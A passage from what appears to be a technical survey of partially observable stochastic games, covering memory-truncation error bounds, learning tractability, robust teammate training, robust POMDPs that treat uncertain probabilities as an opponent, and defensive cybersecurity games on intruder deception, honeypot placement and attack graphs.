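Learned policies rarely store the full history. Many use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after every observation. Others use only the last few steps, which makes them easier to analyse.

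*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* bounds the error for windows of $\ell$ steps. The paper shortens both the agents' common information and their private information. If the agents play an equilibrium of the shortened game, none can gain more than $\epsilon(\ell)$ by switching to a policy with unlimited memory:

$$\epsilon(\ell) = \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,4f(\ell) + 4\gamma\, g(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell)\Big].$$

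Here $f$ bounds the error that shortening causes in the common belief, $f_i$ the error in agent $i$'s private belief, and $g$ the error in predicting what will become common information next. All three must shrink to zero as the window grows. The rules for who learns what must also stay the same over time, and the common belief must not depend on the agents' policies. Kuhn poker violates the last condition, because what a check reveals about a card depends on how the first player uses checks.

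In the paper's example, everyone sees the same noisy signal of a hidden state, and chance redraws the agents' private information at every step. Then $g$ is 0, and $f$ and $f_i$ equal $\alpha^\ell$. Here $\alpha$ is a measure of how strongly the next hidden state depends on the current one, multiplied by the largest factor by which any signal is more likely in one state than in another.

Suppose the hidden state is the location of a victim who switches doors with probability 0.4 at every step, and the shared signal is correct with probability 0.8. Then $\alpha = 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a window of 42 steps, which has more than four trillion possible signal sequences. If the victim never moves, old signals remain as informative as new ones, $\alpha$ is 4, and the bound is useless. After 20 signals from the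 left followed by ten split evenly between the doors, a rescuer should be almost certain that the victim is behind the left door, but one who remembers only the last ten signals gives that door a probability of 0.5.

### When learning is tractable

The number of episodes a learner needs, called the sample complexity, grows exponentially with episode length in the worst case, even for one agent, because the observations may reveal nothing useful. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, exclude such cases by requiring games to be "weakly revealing", which means that any two different distributions over states must produce clearly different distributions over joint observations. The smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities measures how clearly they differ. For the rescuers' two signals, this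 value is 0.6, and it would be 0 if the signals were correct only half the time.

A learning algorithm that controls all the agents can find an approximate equilibrium of a weakly revealing game in a polynomial number of episodes if there are few agents. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It gives each combination of policies the highest value that any of these models allows, then plays an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, because the table covers all deterministic policies.

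A learner that controls only one agent may need exponentially many episodes, even in a zero-sum game against an opponent whose fixed policy it knows, because it never finds out what the opponent observed. Learning becomes feasible if the players can watch replays that show everyone's observations and actions, as in many video games. The learner's average shortfall from the value it could guarantee then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ episodes.

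To reduce computation as well, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, let the agents share some of their information, for example after a delay. They prove that informative observations alone are not enough to make the computation efficient. With both informative observations and sharing, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. In general-sum games, the equilibrium it finds is a correlated equilibrium or a weaker version of one.

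In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) have agents learn without any sharing. Each agent has its own state and can affect the others' rewards but not their states. The game must also have a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its state or action. A reward shared by all agents is one example. Like the more cautious rescuers above, each agent moves only part of the way towards its best response in each round.

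These agents remember $m$ steps, and their error is at most $8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\rho$ measures how quickly old information loses its influence. With a horizon of 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\rho = 0.5$, remembering 18 steps keeps the error below 1, out of a possible total reward of 100. A longer memory reduces this error but requires more episodes, because the agents must see each possible window often enough to learn from it.

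| Result | Main conditions | Episodes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Weakly revealing joint observations | Polynomial for few agents | Not efficient |
| Liu and Zhang | Informative observations, shared information | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
| Cai and colleagues | The same, plus access to the state in training | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Separate states, fading influence of the past, a potential | Quasi-polynomial, even for many agents | Quasi-polynomial, even for many agents |

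The conditions partly conflict. Most of these results require informative observations, but Jordan and Kamgarpour's result requires noisy ones, because a very precise observation can magnify a small difference between two beliefs.

### Robust teammates without sabotage

Agents often train with copies of themselves, which is called self-play. In zero-sum games this tends to make them robust, because each player gains by exposing the other's weaknesses. Teammates have no reason to do so and may fail with an unfamiliar partner. Adding an adversary that tries to lower the team's reward doesn't solve this, because the adversary can simply refuse to cooperate, which teaches its partner nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They prevent it by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response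 to at least one policy that its partner could have:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \operatorname{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

$O_i$ is the adversarial objective, such as a low reward for the partner, and $\operatorname{BR}_i$ is the set of best responses. For example, suppose two players earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, but the second player also has an action that always makes both of them lose 1. An unrestricted adversary in the second role always chooses that losing action, while a rational one picks whichever of its other actions the first player uses less often. The first player therefore learns to use both its actions equally often, which earns 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

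Rational policy gradient (RPG) enforces this restriction by giving each adversary a separate training partner, the manipulator. The adversary's only objective is to maximize its reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but only by influencing what the adversary learns. RPG trains the manipulator by calculating how its policy affects the adversary's next learning step.

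Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a shared kitchen. In one experiment, they looked for pairs of cooks whose strategies differed from those of other pairs. They did this by rewarding high scores when partners played together and low scores when cooks from different pairs did. The table gives the results for a cramped kitchen.

| Method | Score within a pair | Score across pairs |
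|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The older methods seem to find more diverse strategies, but their cooks get low scores by blocking the plate dispenser. The kitchen has little room for real diversity, so RPG's cooks work well with everyone. RPG can also find real weaknesses. One cook trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with a rational adversary, because it relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen and the adversary moved counterclockwise.

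In a game about collecting coins of the same colour, agents trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against the strongest rational attack. One version of RPG scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under attack, but it had trained against the same kind of adversary. The version that promotes diversity scored 0.98 in training but only 0.25 under attack. RPG has no proof of convergence, and it made diversity training about three times slower.

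Lauffer and colleagues define a general POSG, but the policies they train depend only on the latest observation. They expect the method to work with memory too. Their experiments include Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Self-play agents trained with extra randomness worked together surprisingly well compared with earlier research, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest the lack of memory as one possible explanation.

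### Cooperation through inference about partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* also starts from a general POSG and keeps policies that use the full history, but tests them only on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets -1. Both agents see what happened in the previous round, so only the partner's policy is hidden from each agent.

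Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against simple agents with random policies that react only to the previous round. It has to work out from the game itself which kind of partner it has. The paper's new learning method trains a recurrent network to predict actions, observations and rewards, and uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds. The agent then chooses action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

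$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q(h,a)\big),$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, $Q$ is the simulated future reward, and $\beta$ controls how much that reward counts.

In experiments with ten random seeds, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the simple agents or told the learners whom they were playing. The paper's explanation is that unknown partners force a learner to adapt during the game, and a partner can extort an adaptive learner by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

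The researchers tested these steps separately. An agent trained against a frozen adaptive learner learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with the new method and 1.25 with a standard actor-critic method. Pairs of extorting agents then moved towards cooperation when they trained together, but some pairs using actor-critic later returned to defection.

Papers often state a general POSG and then solve a narrower problem, which limits what their results show. Neither RPG nor the study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma tests agents that have both memory and private information about the state of the game, the combination that makes POSGs so hard to solve. RPG's agents have private information but no memory, and the prisoner's dilemma agents have only memory.

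### Teams of language models

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents as a POSG. The agents solve tasks over several rounds, and each consults one peer per round. The state consists of the task information and every agent's unknown abilities. An action is the choice of a peer, and the observation is the peer's response together with the agent's record of earlier interactions. The reward measures performance, such as whether the answer is correct or how much it has improved.

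Solving the full POSG is NEXP-hard, so Choi and colleagues simplify the problem. Each agent separately learns which peer to consult. It receives summary features of all agents' previous responses, then chooses the peer with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. This method improved performance, whereas prompting the models to explore often worked less well than choosing peers at random.

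In a simpler experiment, a model repeatedly delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model, all from 2025 or earlier, tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one. Because the peers' abilities were fixed, the experiment tested a single agent's exploration rather than a game.

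*SOM* (2026) uses a POSG to describe one language-model agent that models its opponents over repeated episodes. The agent's history includes its rewards as well as its observations and actions.

*MASBench* (2026) uses a different formal model of such teams, which gives each agent a memory and separate functions for observing, acting and communicating. This model translates easily into a POSG, in which sending a message is part of an action and receiving it is part of the next observation. However, there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, so no method that lists all observations is feasible.

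In *Dr. MAS* (2026), one agent acts at a time, and the state is that agent's context, such as the conversation so far or a shared memory. If all agents read the same context and it contains everything relevant to the task, the team faces a turn-based multi-agent MDP. If they read different parts, each agent's context is an observation rather than the state, and the team faces a Dec-POMDP.

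## Treating unknown probabilities as an opponent

The games so far all have at least two agents, but a POSG can also help a single agent whose POMDP has uncertain probabilities. These probabilities usually come from data or expert judgement, and Badings and colleagues warn that small errors in them can make a seemingly optimal policy perform badly. Averaging over the possible values would require a probability for each one, which may not be available. For example, Badings and colleagues describe a self-driving car known only to weigh between 950 and 1,050 kg. That range gives no reason to consider one weight more likely than another.

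A cautious planner can instead look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, as if an opponent chose the probabilities. Researchers call this imaginary opponent "nature".

### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP has the same components as a POMDP, except that a set of possible probabilities replaces the exact ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the version with a visible state, describes this "uncertainty set" as everything that is plausible given the data. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\theta$ is nature's policy for choosing from the set, the agent can guarantee

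$$V^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, \theta\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

Suppose a lone rescuer listens once and then opens a door, earning 1 if the victim is behind it. The signal is correct with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Following the construction in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, we can turn this problem into a zero-sum POSG:

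1. Chance places the victim behind the left or right door.
2. The rescuer listens. The game moves to a state that records the victim's door and the rescuer's action, and it is nature's turn.
3. Nature chooses the signal's accuracy. The options 0.6 and 0.9 are enough, because nature can produce any accuracy in between by randomising.
4. Chance draws the signal with this accuracy. The new state records the door and the signal.
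5. The rescuer, who sees only the signal, opens a door. Nature loses whatever the rescuer earns.

The rescuer should follow the signal, nature should choose 0.6, and the value of the game is 0.6.

The rescuer never sees nature's choice, while nature sees the rescuer's action and remembers its own choices. The modeller decides what else nature sees. In general, both players receive public observations and may also have private ones. If nature sees everything, the game is a one-sided POSG.

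### When nature has to commit

The modeller must also decide whether nature can change the probabilities it has chosen. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* illustrates this with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature can choose only once. Wind changes over time, so nature can choose again at every step. Other cases fall in between, such as a city that tries out different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, then settles on one.

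If nature has to commit to fixed values, the state of the POSG also records those values. Letting nature choose only among the extreme values may then not be enough. A microphone whose accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability, differs from one whose accuracy is always 0.75, because a rescuer who hears many signals can work out which accuracy the first microphone has.

When the agent sees the state, it often makes no difference whether nature commits. This holds for finite-horizon and discounted rewards if the uncertainty set is "rectangular", meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for others. The agent then needs no memory, so nature has no reason to change its choice. But an agent in a POMDP does need memory, and *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* gives an example in which commitment matters even though the set is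 rectangular.

We can picture the example with two bent coins, which land heads with unknown probabilities $p$ and $q$, each between 0.1 and 0.9. A light turns green or blue with equal probability. If the light is blue, chance tosses the second coin. If it is green, chance tosses the first coin with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The agent sees the light but not the toss, and chooses action $a$ or $b$.

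| Toss | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| **First coin, heads (probability $p$)** | 200 | 0 |
| **First coin, tails** | 0 | 100 |
| **Second coin, heads (probability $q$)** | 0 | 200 |
| **Second coin, tails** | 100 | 0 |

If nature has to fix $p$ and $q$ before the light comes on, the value is 66.67. The agent guarantees this by choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 after green and 0.7 after blue, which makes its expected reward the same for all $p$ and $q$.

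If nature can choose after seeing the light, the value falls to 65.5. After green, nature now sets $q$ to 0.1. It avoided 0.1 before because the same $q$ would have applied after blue, where the agent could have earned 90 by always choosing $a$. Under its new best policy, the agent chooses $a$ with probability 2/3 after blue. Its old policy would guarantee only 62.67.

The order of moves can matter even more. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$ and action $b$ gives the same reward with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is again between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing $p$, it can reduce the chance of a reward to 0.1, and the value is 30. If nature has to choose first and the agent doesn't see the choice, nature's best option is $p = 0.5$ and the value is 150.

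*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* classifies six earlier works on robust POMDPs by these assumptions. In four of them, nature makes a new choice at every step after seeing the agent's action. In the other two, nature commits before the agent acts. One of the four describes its problem as a single fixed but unknown model, although its algorithm lets nature change the model at every step.

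The paper includes a proof that the finite-horizon game always has a Nash equilibrium, so the agent has an optimal policy. The usual theorem for finite games doesn't apply because nature can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so the proof uses a version of the occupancy state instead. The paper leaves the discounted infinite-horizon case open.

### A list of candidate models

Sometimes an agent doesn't know which of several models is correct. Bovy and colleagues give the example of experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population will respond to protection measures. In their multi-environment POMDP, one model on a finite list is correct throughout, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the list. The models may differ in their transitions, observations and rewards, but the rewards must be on the same scale to be comparable.

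In the corresponding one-sided POSG, nature picks a model at the start, and this choice becomes a hidden part of the state. Nature makes no further decisions, so the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, except that an opponent has chosen its initial belief.

This makes the problem easier than a general one-sided POSG. Each policy has a vector $\alpha$, whose entry $\alpha(i)$ is the expected reward if model $i$ is correct. Nature looks for the distribution $b$ over models that solves

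$$\min_b \max_{\alpha} \sum_i b(i)\,\alpha(i).$$

A linear program finds this distribution, and its dual gives the probabilities with which the agent should mix its policies.

For example, suppose one expert puts the probability that the victim is behind the left door at 0.9, and another puts it at 0.1. They agree that the rescuer's signal is correct with probability 0.8. The table shows the chance of finding the victim.

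| Policy | First expert is right | Second expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Always go left** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Always go right** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Follow the signal** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nature picks each expert with probability 0.5, no policy does better than 0.8, so the rescuer should follow the signal. Doing so is 0.1 worse than trusting the right expert but 0.7 better than trusting the wrong one.

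For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration, which normally improves its bounds for one given initial belief. Their version uses the linear program to find the worst initial belief before each new search. They tested it with a one-hour time limit.

In a bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts, the algorithm took 58 seconds when the experts disagreed only about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed only about observations, and 34 minutes when they disagreed about both. With four or five states, it didn't reach the required precision within the hour in any of these cases. Bovy and colleagues selected difficult instances because most of the random models they generated were easy to solve.

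Disagreements about observations were usually easier to handle than disagreements about transitions. The second kind can be converted into the first, but each new state must contain a copy of the old state for every model, so three states and three models become 3³ = 27 states.

The other test problem was RockSample, in which a rover looks for good rocks on a grid. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, finding a robust policy took about twice as long as solving all the candidate models separately when there were two models, 18 times as long when there were three, and 65 times as long when there were four.

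### From games to robust POMDPs

A game can also be turned into a robust POMDP. In October 2026, Latha and colleagues proved that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player zero-sum POSGs with alternating turns, under three conditions. The uncertainty set must be rectangular, nature must be able to make a new choice at every step, and its options for each state and action must be the mixtures of finitely many distributions. Probability intervals meet the last condition.

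To convert a game, Latha and colleagues turn every state where player 2 moves into one where the agent has only a dummy action. Nature then chooses a mixture of the distributions that player 2's actions would have produced. A hidden label in the next state records player 2's action, so rewards can still depend on it.

Nature in a robust POMDP chooses a distribution for every possible state, and the one for the actual state takes effect. Nature can therefore respond differently to two states that it can't tell apart, which a player in an ordinary POSG can't do. Latha and colleagues show that an ordinary POSG can simulate this ability if we rescale the rewards.

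The equivalence preserves the whole probability distribution of the total reward, up to a constant factor. The factor appears because each step of the robust POMDP becomes two steps of the game. For example, a discount factor of 0.81 becomes 0.9 for each of the two steps, and all totals are multiplied by 0.9. Since the whole distribution is preserved, the result covers agents that maximise their average reward and also agents that care about risk, such as one that maximises its average reward in the worst 5% of cases.

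*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for logical goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding danger forever. Results about games, such as how hard it is to decide whether a player can reach a goal with probability 1, therefore apply directly to robust POMDPs.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

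A common objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much reward. Suppose the rescuer whose signal has an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9 earns 10 for choosing the correct door, loses 20 for the wrong one, and gets 0 for walking away. At the worst-case accuracy of 0.6, following the signal earns $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, so the robust policy is to walk away. If the accuracy is actually 0.8, that policy gives up an average reward of 4.

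Giving nature too much freedom makes this worse. Bovy and colleagues consider earlier methods for robust POMDPs too conservative when the possible models are given as a list, partly because they let nature change the model at every step. For example, suppose a microphone may be wired backwards, so that its signals are correct with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. The rescuer can test it once with a sound from a known direction before listening for the victim.

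If the wiring stays the same, the rescuer should follow the victim's signal after a correct test and do the opposite after an incorrect one. This finds the victim with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If nature could rewire the microphone after the test, the signal would be worthless and the guarantee would fall to 0.5.

A modeller can therefore avoid some of the excess caution by letting nature vary the probabilities only in ways that the real source of uncertainty could, and by collecting data to shrink the uncertainty set. The RockSample experiments also suggest that robust policies need not sacrifice much reward. They earned nearly as much as the best policies for the individual models, and far more than an agent planning for the wrong model could earn in the worst case. But this comparison covers only small grids with at most four candidate models.

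Another option is to keep an existing policy and measure how robust it is. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the observation probabilities can differ from the model's while a given policy remains acceptable. Unlike robust planning, this doesn't require specifying an uncertainty set in advance.

### Games with uncertain probabilities

Robust POMDPs use a POSG with known probabilities to describe one agent's uncertainty. In a game between real agents, the probabilities may also be uncertain. In 2023, Badings and colleagues knew of no work on POSGs with uncertain probabilities, and the results on robust and multi-environment POMDPs don't cover this case.

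Treating unknown probabilities as an opponent gives each player a different worst case. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit if a coin lands heads, which happens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Player 1's worst case is an average gain of 0.4, while player 2's is an average loss of 0.6, so this zero-sum game has no single value. From player 1's point of view, nature and player 2 are a team. If they have the same information, we can treat them as one player. Otherwise, finding their best joint response is as hard as planning for a team.

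Researchers have begun to study uncertain probabilities in games where the players see the state. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers checking properties of such games. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) cites a proof by Solan that a small change in the probabilities only slightly affects the long-run value of a two-player zero-sum game, as long as impossible transitions stay impossible. The paper leaves open whether players can find strategies that remain nearly optimal in all games with similar probabilities.

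## Cybersecurity

In *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, Horák focuses mainly on well-funded, often state-backed attackers who try to stay unnoticed in a computer network for months or years. A model of such an intrusion needs a long horizon and hidden information on both sides. The defender sees only unreliable alerts, while the attacker doesn't know which machines are traps or whether an alert has already revealed the intrusion. Both sides also change their plans as they learn more.

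A POSG has all of these features, but the general model is too hard to solve for a realistic network. Researchers therefore simplify it, usually by assuming one side has full information.

### Deceiving an intruder

In 2017, Horák, Zhu and Bošanský used a one-sided POSG to study what a defender should do after detecting an intruder. The usual response is to block the intruder immediately, but a blocked intruder may come back unnoticed. The defender can instead "engage" the intruder, for example by supplying false data while collecting evidence. This works only as long as the intruder thinks the data may be real.

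Horák describes the game for a network with three layers, like that of a power plant. The outer layer provides services to customers, the second stores confidential data, and the third controls physical equipment. The table shows how the problem fits the definition of a POSG.

| Component | In the deception game |
|---|---|
| **Agents** | An attacker and a defender |
| **States** | The attacker's position (outside or in one of the three layers), and whether the detection system has noticed the attacker |
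| **Attacker's actions** | Wait, move one layer deeper, steal data quietly, or cause open damage |
| **Defender's actions** | Engage or block after detection, none before |
| **Transitions** | Moving deeper leads to detection with probability 0.2, and stealing data with probability 0.1. Blocking and open damage both put the attacker back outside. |
| **Attacker's observations** | The attacker's own position, but not whether the system has noticed the attacker |
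| **Defender's observations** | Everything |
| **Rewards** | The defender's loss, which the attacker maximises and the defender minimises, with a discount factor of 0.95 |

The next table gives the defender's loss per step when the attacker is in layer $i$. Negative losses are gains from learning about the attacker's methods.

| Attacker's action | Not detected | Detected, defender engages | Detected, defender blocks |
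|---|---|---|---|
| **Move deeper** | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| **Steal data** | $15i$ | −2 | 0 |
| **Cause open damage** | $25i$ | $25i$ | 0 |

The model gives the defender full information and the attacker partial information, so heuristic search value iteration can solve the game. A real defender knows nothing about the intruder before the first alert, but it has no decision to make until then, so the information would be useless. After an alert, the defender can reconstruct almost the whole attack from the traces it has left.

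The defender can influence the attacker's belief through the choice between engaging and blocking. Let $b$ be the probability that the attacker assigns to having been detected, and let $e$ be the probability that the defender engages a detected attacker. If the attacker steals data and is still in the network afterwards, the new belief is

$$b' = \frac{b\,e + 0.1\,(1-b)}{b\,e + (1-b)}.$$

If the defender always blocks, $e$ is 0 and $b'$ is always 0.1. An attacker who is still in the network can then be fairly sure that the last theft went unnoticed, so they keep stealing. If the defender always engages, $e$ is 1 and the belief rises towards 1. The attacker eventually concludes that the data are probably worthless and switches to open damage, which engaging doesn't prevent. With $e = 0.8$, the belief settles at 0.5.

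The equilibrium policy also keeps the attacker in doubt. Horák finds that the attacker's belief settles at 0.4968, a level at which stealing data still seems worthwhile. The defender engages less often when the attacker is more suspicious, and more often in the deeper layers, where the value of the data makes the attacker more willing to risk being deceived.

The equilibrium policy has an expected total loss of 282.2, about a third less than the 429.4 from always blocking. Most of this improvement comes from engaging the attacker instead of always blocking. If the defender always engages, the attacker's best strategy is to go straight to the third layer, steal data twice, cause open damage and start again. Under the rules above, the defender then loses about 325. Blocking at the right moments reduces this loss by another 13%.

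Engaging also gives the defender time to check whether an alert was a false alarm. Against the most damaging attacker, the defender waits 4.6 steps on average between the first alert and blocking. Horák sees this delay as a major advantage, because blocking legitimate users disrupts a network. But the game contains no legitimate users, so the calculated losses don't include this benefit.

### Placing honeypots

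A honeypot is a fake machine, service or vulnerability set up as a trap. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any contact with it is strong evidence of an attack. Horák and colleagues later used a one-sided POSG to decide where to place honeypots against an attacker who already controls one machine and moves through the network towards a target, such as the main database.

Here the defender has partial information, and the attacker sees everything that has happened so far, which is the worst case for the defender.

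At each step, the defender turns a fixed number of connections between machines into honeypots. At the same time, the attacker picks a route to the target from any machine they already control. Every connection has a cost to the attacker, such as time, and a honeypot raises this cost. If the route includes a honeypot, the attacker stops there and keeps the machines gained so far. The defender learns where the attacker stopped and can move the honeypots before the attacker chooses a new route. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost of reaching the target, and the defender tries to maximise it.

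Even this well-informed attacker doesn't know where the honeypots currently are, so the defender benefits from randomising. For example, suppose there are two direct connections to the target, and using either costs the attacker 10, or 40 if it has a honeypot. A defender with one honeypot who always picked the same connection would achieve nothing, because the attacker would use the other. If the defender picks at random, the attacker's expected cost is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 40 = 25$. With three connections it would be 20, because the attacker would be more likely to avoid the honeypot.

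The main difficulty is the number of states, because the state is the set of machines that the attacker controls. With $n$ machines, there can be $2^{n-2}+1$ states, or 262,145 for 20 machines. *Compact Representation of Value Function* introduced a way to avoid listing them all, and Horák develops it further. The defender stores only the probability that the attacker controls each machine, rather than a probability for every set of machines.

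This summary loses information. If the attacker controls each of two machines with probability 0.5, they might always control both or neither, or always exactly one. The solver therefore assumes the worst belief that fits the summary. If the matrix $A$ turns a belief $b$ into its summary $\chi = Ab$, the value satisfies

$$\tilde V(\chi) = \min_{b:\,Ab=\chi} \big[H(\tilde V \circ A)\big](b),$$

where $H$ is the one-step backup for one-sided games and $\tilde V \circ A$ is the value of a belief's summary. Horák proves that $\tilde V(Ab)$ is never higher than the true value $V(b)$. The defender can rely on the result as a guarantee, but the best policy might achieve more.

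The number of actions is also a problem, since a defender placing three honeypots on 20 connections has 1,140 possible placements. The solver uses the double oracle method within each step, adding placements and routes only when they improve on those it already has.

Horák tested the solver on random networks with a two-hour time limit. The original algorithm, which uses full beliefs, solved only the smallest networks, which had 8 to 12 machines and one honeypot. With summaries and double oracle, the solver solved most networks with 24 machines and two honeypots, averaging less than 20 minutes when it succeeded. With a faster but inexact way of choosing placements, it solved most networks with 14 machines and up to six honeypots. Where the exact method also finished, the two methods' guarantees differed by at most 0.6%.

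A security expert also provided a more typical office network, with several copies of each server that could become a honeypot. The defender can use only one copy as a honeypot, so that legitimate users can keep working. Without honeypots, the cheapest route to the target costs 50. The table shows the effect of a single honeypot.

| Copies of each server | Attacker's guaranteed cost | Increase | Computing time |
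|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.4 | 38.8% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 63.3 | 26.6% | 99 minutes |

The larger network has 52 nodes and 504 connections, and a full belief might have to cover about $10^{15}$ states. Horák expects that the solver could handle even larger networks of this kind by storing only the sum of the probabilities for identical copies, instead of a separate probability for each. In *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues reduce the network to a smaller "core" graph before running the solver. They report that this makes larger networks feasible without lowering solution quality.

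The honeypot game leaves out ordinary detection systems, whose alerts are less reliable than those from honeypots. Adding them would require random observations, and Horák considers this a natural next step.

### Generating a game from a description of the system

Writing such a game by hand takes time, and networks change often. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022) generates the game automatically from the system's configuration, the results of a network scan and a database of known vulnerabilities. The program MulVAL combines these into an attack graph, which shows the capabilities the attacker starts with, such as access to a public website, and the new ones each action could add.

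The attack graph then becomes a turn-based game. The state records which capabilities the attacker has, and each of the attacker's actions adds a new one with a certain probability. Rules determine which responses are available to the defender in each situation. In one example, a defender who notices that the attacker controls a server can patch the server, which removes both the vulnerability and the attacker's control with probability 0.85.

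The attacker sees everything, but the defender can't observe some of the attacker's actions. In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, the published version of this work, Khakpour and Parker remove the hidden information by merging each chain of hidden actions with the visible action that follows it. For example, if a hidden action succeeds with probability 0.8 and the next, visible action with probability 0.74, the merged action succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.592$. Both players can see everything in the new game, so an existing model checker can solve it.

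Khakpour and Parker prove that the defender's best policy in the new game is also valid in the original if the defender can observe every capability that triggers a defence and the goal does not depend on hidden facts or on the number of steps. These conditions make the problem much easier because the defender never has to act on a guess about what the attacker controls, whereas in the honeypot game the defender must guess at every step.

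The method was tested on a small system in which the attacker tries to make a database server unavailable. The attack graph has 50 nodes and 18 attack steps. The tests varied how many of the 14 types of attacker action give the defender a chance to respond, and the defender's costs were calculated for three businesses with different priorities. These costs include the damage and the price of the defences, such as lost revenue when the defender stops a service.

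| Types of action the defender can respond to | States | Probability of blocking the attack | Cost for a tax system | Cost for an image host | Cost for a hotel booking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,600 | 0.31 | 732 | 732 | 732 |
| 4 | 47,000 | 0.67 | 277 | 266 | 318 |
| 6 | 97,000 | 0.68 | 205 | 185 | 245 |

Going from four types to six hardly changes the probability of blocking the attack, but it lowers the costs by 23% to 30%. A defender who looked only at the probability would therefore underestimate the value of better detection.

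Khakpour and Parker also ran about 1,240 experiments on a real network of 16 machines with 155 types of vulnerability. The model checker took about two minutes for a game with 1.4 million states, but larger attack graphs with many possible defences produced too many states. Merging hidden actions also reduces the size of these games. In one experiment, making four of the attacker's actions unobservable reduced the total number of states and transitions from 9.7 million to 0.6 million. Merging steps to which the defender has no response can similarly shrink a game without hidden information.

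### Where the numbers come from

Horák chose the probabilities and losses in the deception game after discussing them with an expert. The results can depend heavily on such estimates. If the detection system noticed data theft with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the loss from always blocking would fall from 429 to about 310. That reduction is almost as large as the improvement from switching to the equilibrium policy.

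Khakpour and Parker base their probabilities partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how severe vulnerabilities are and how easy they are to exploit. These ratings are convenient for automatic modelling because they are available for most known vulnerabilities. But they don't measure how often a particular attacker would succeed, which also depends on the attacker's skills and resources. Experts still have to supply some of the numbers, including the probability that a defence works.

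Measurements can replace some of these estimates. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the network, in three stages:

1. Researchers run the digital twin to collect statistics, which they use to build a simulator.
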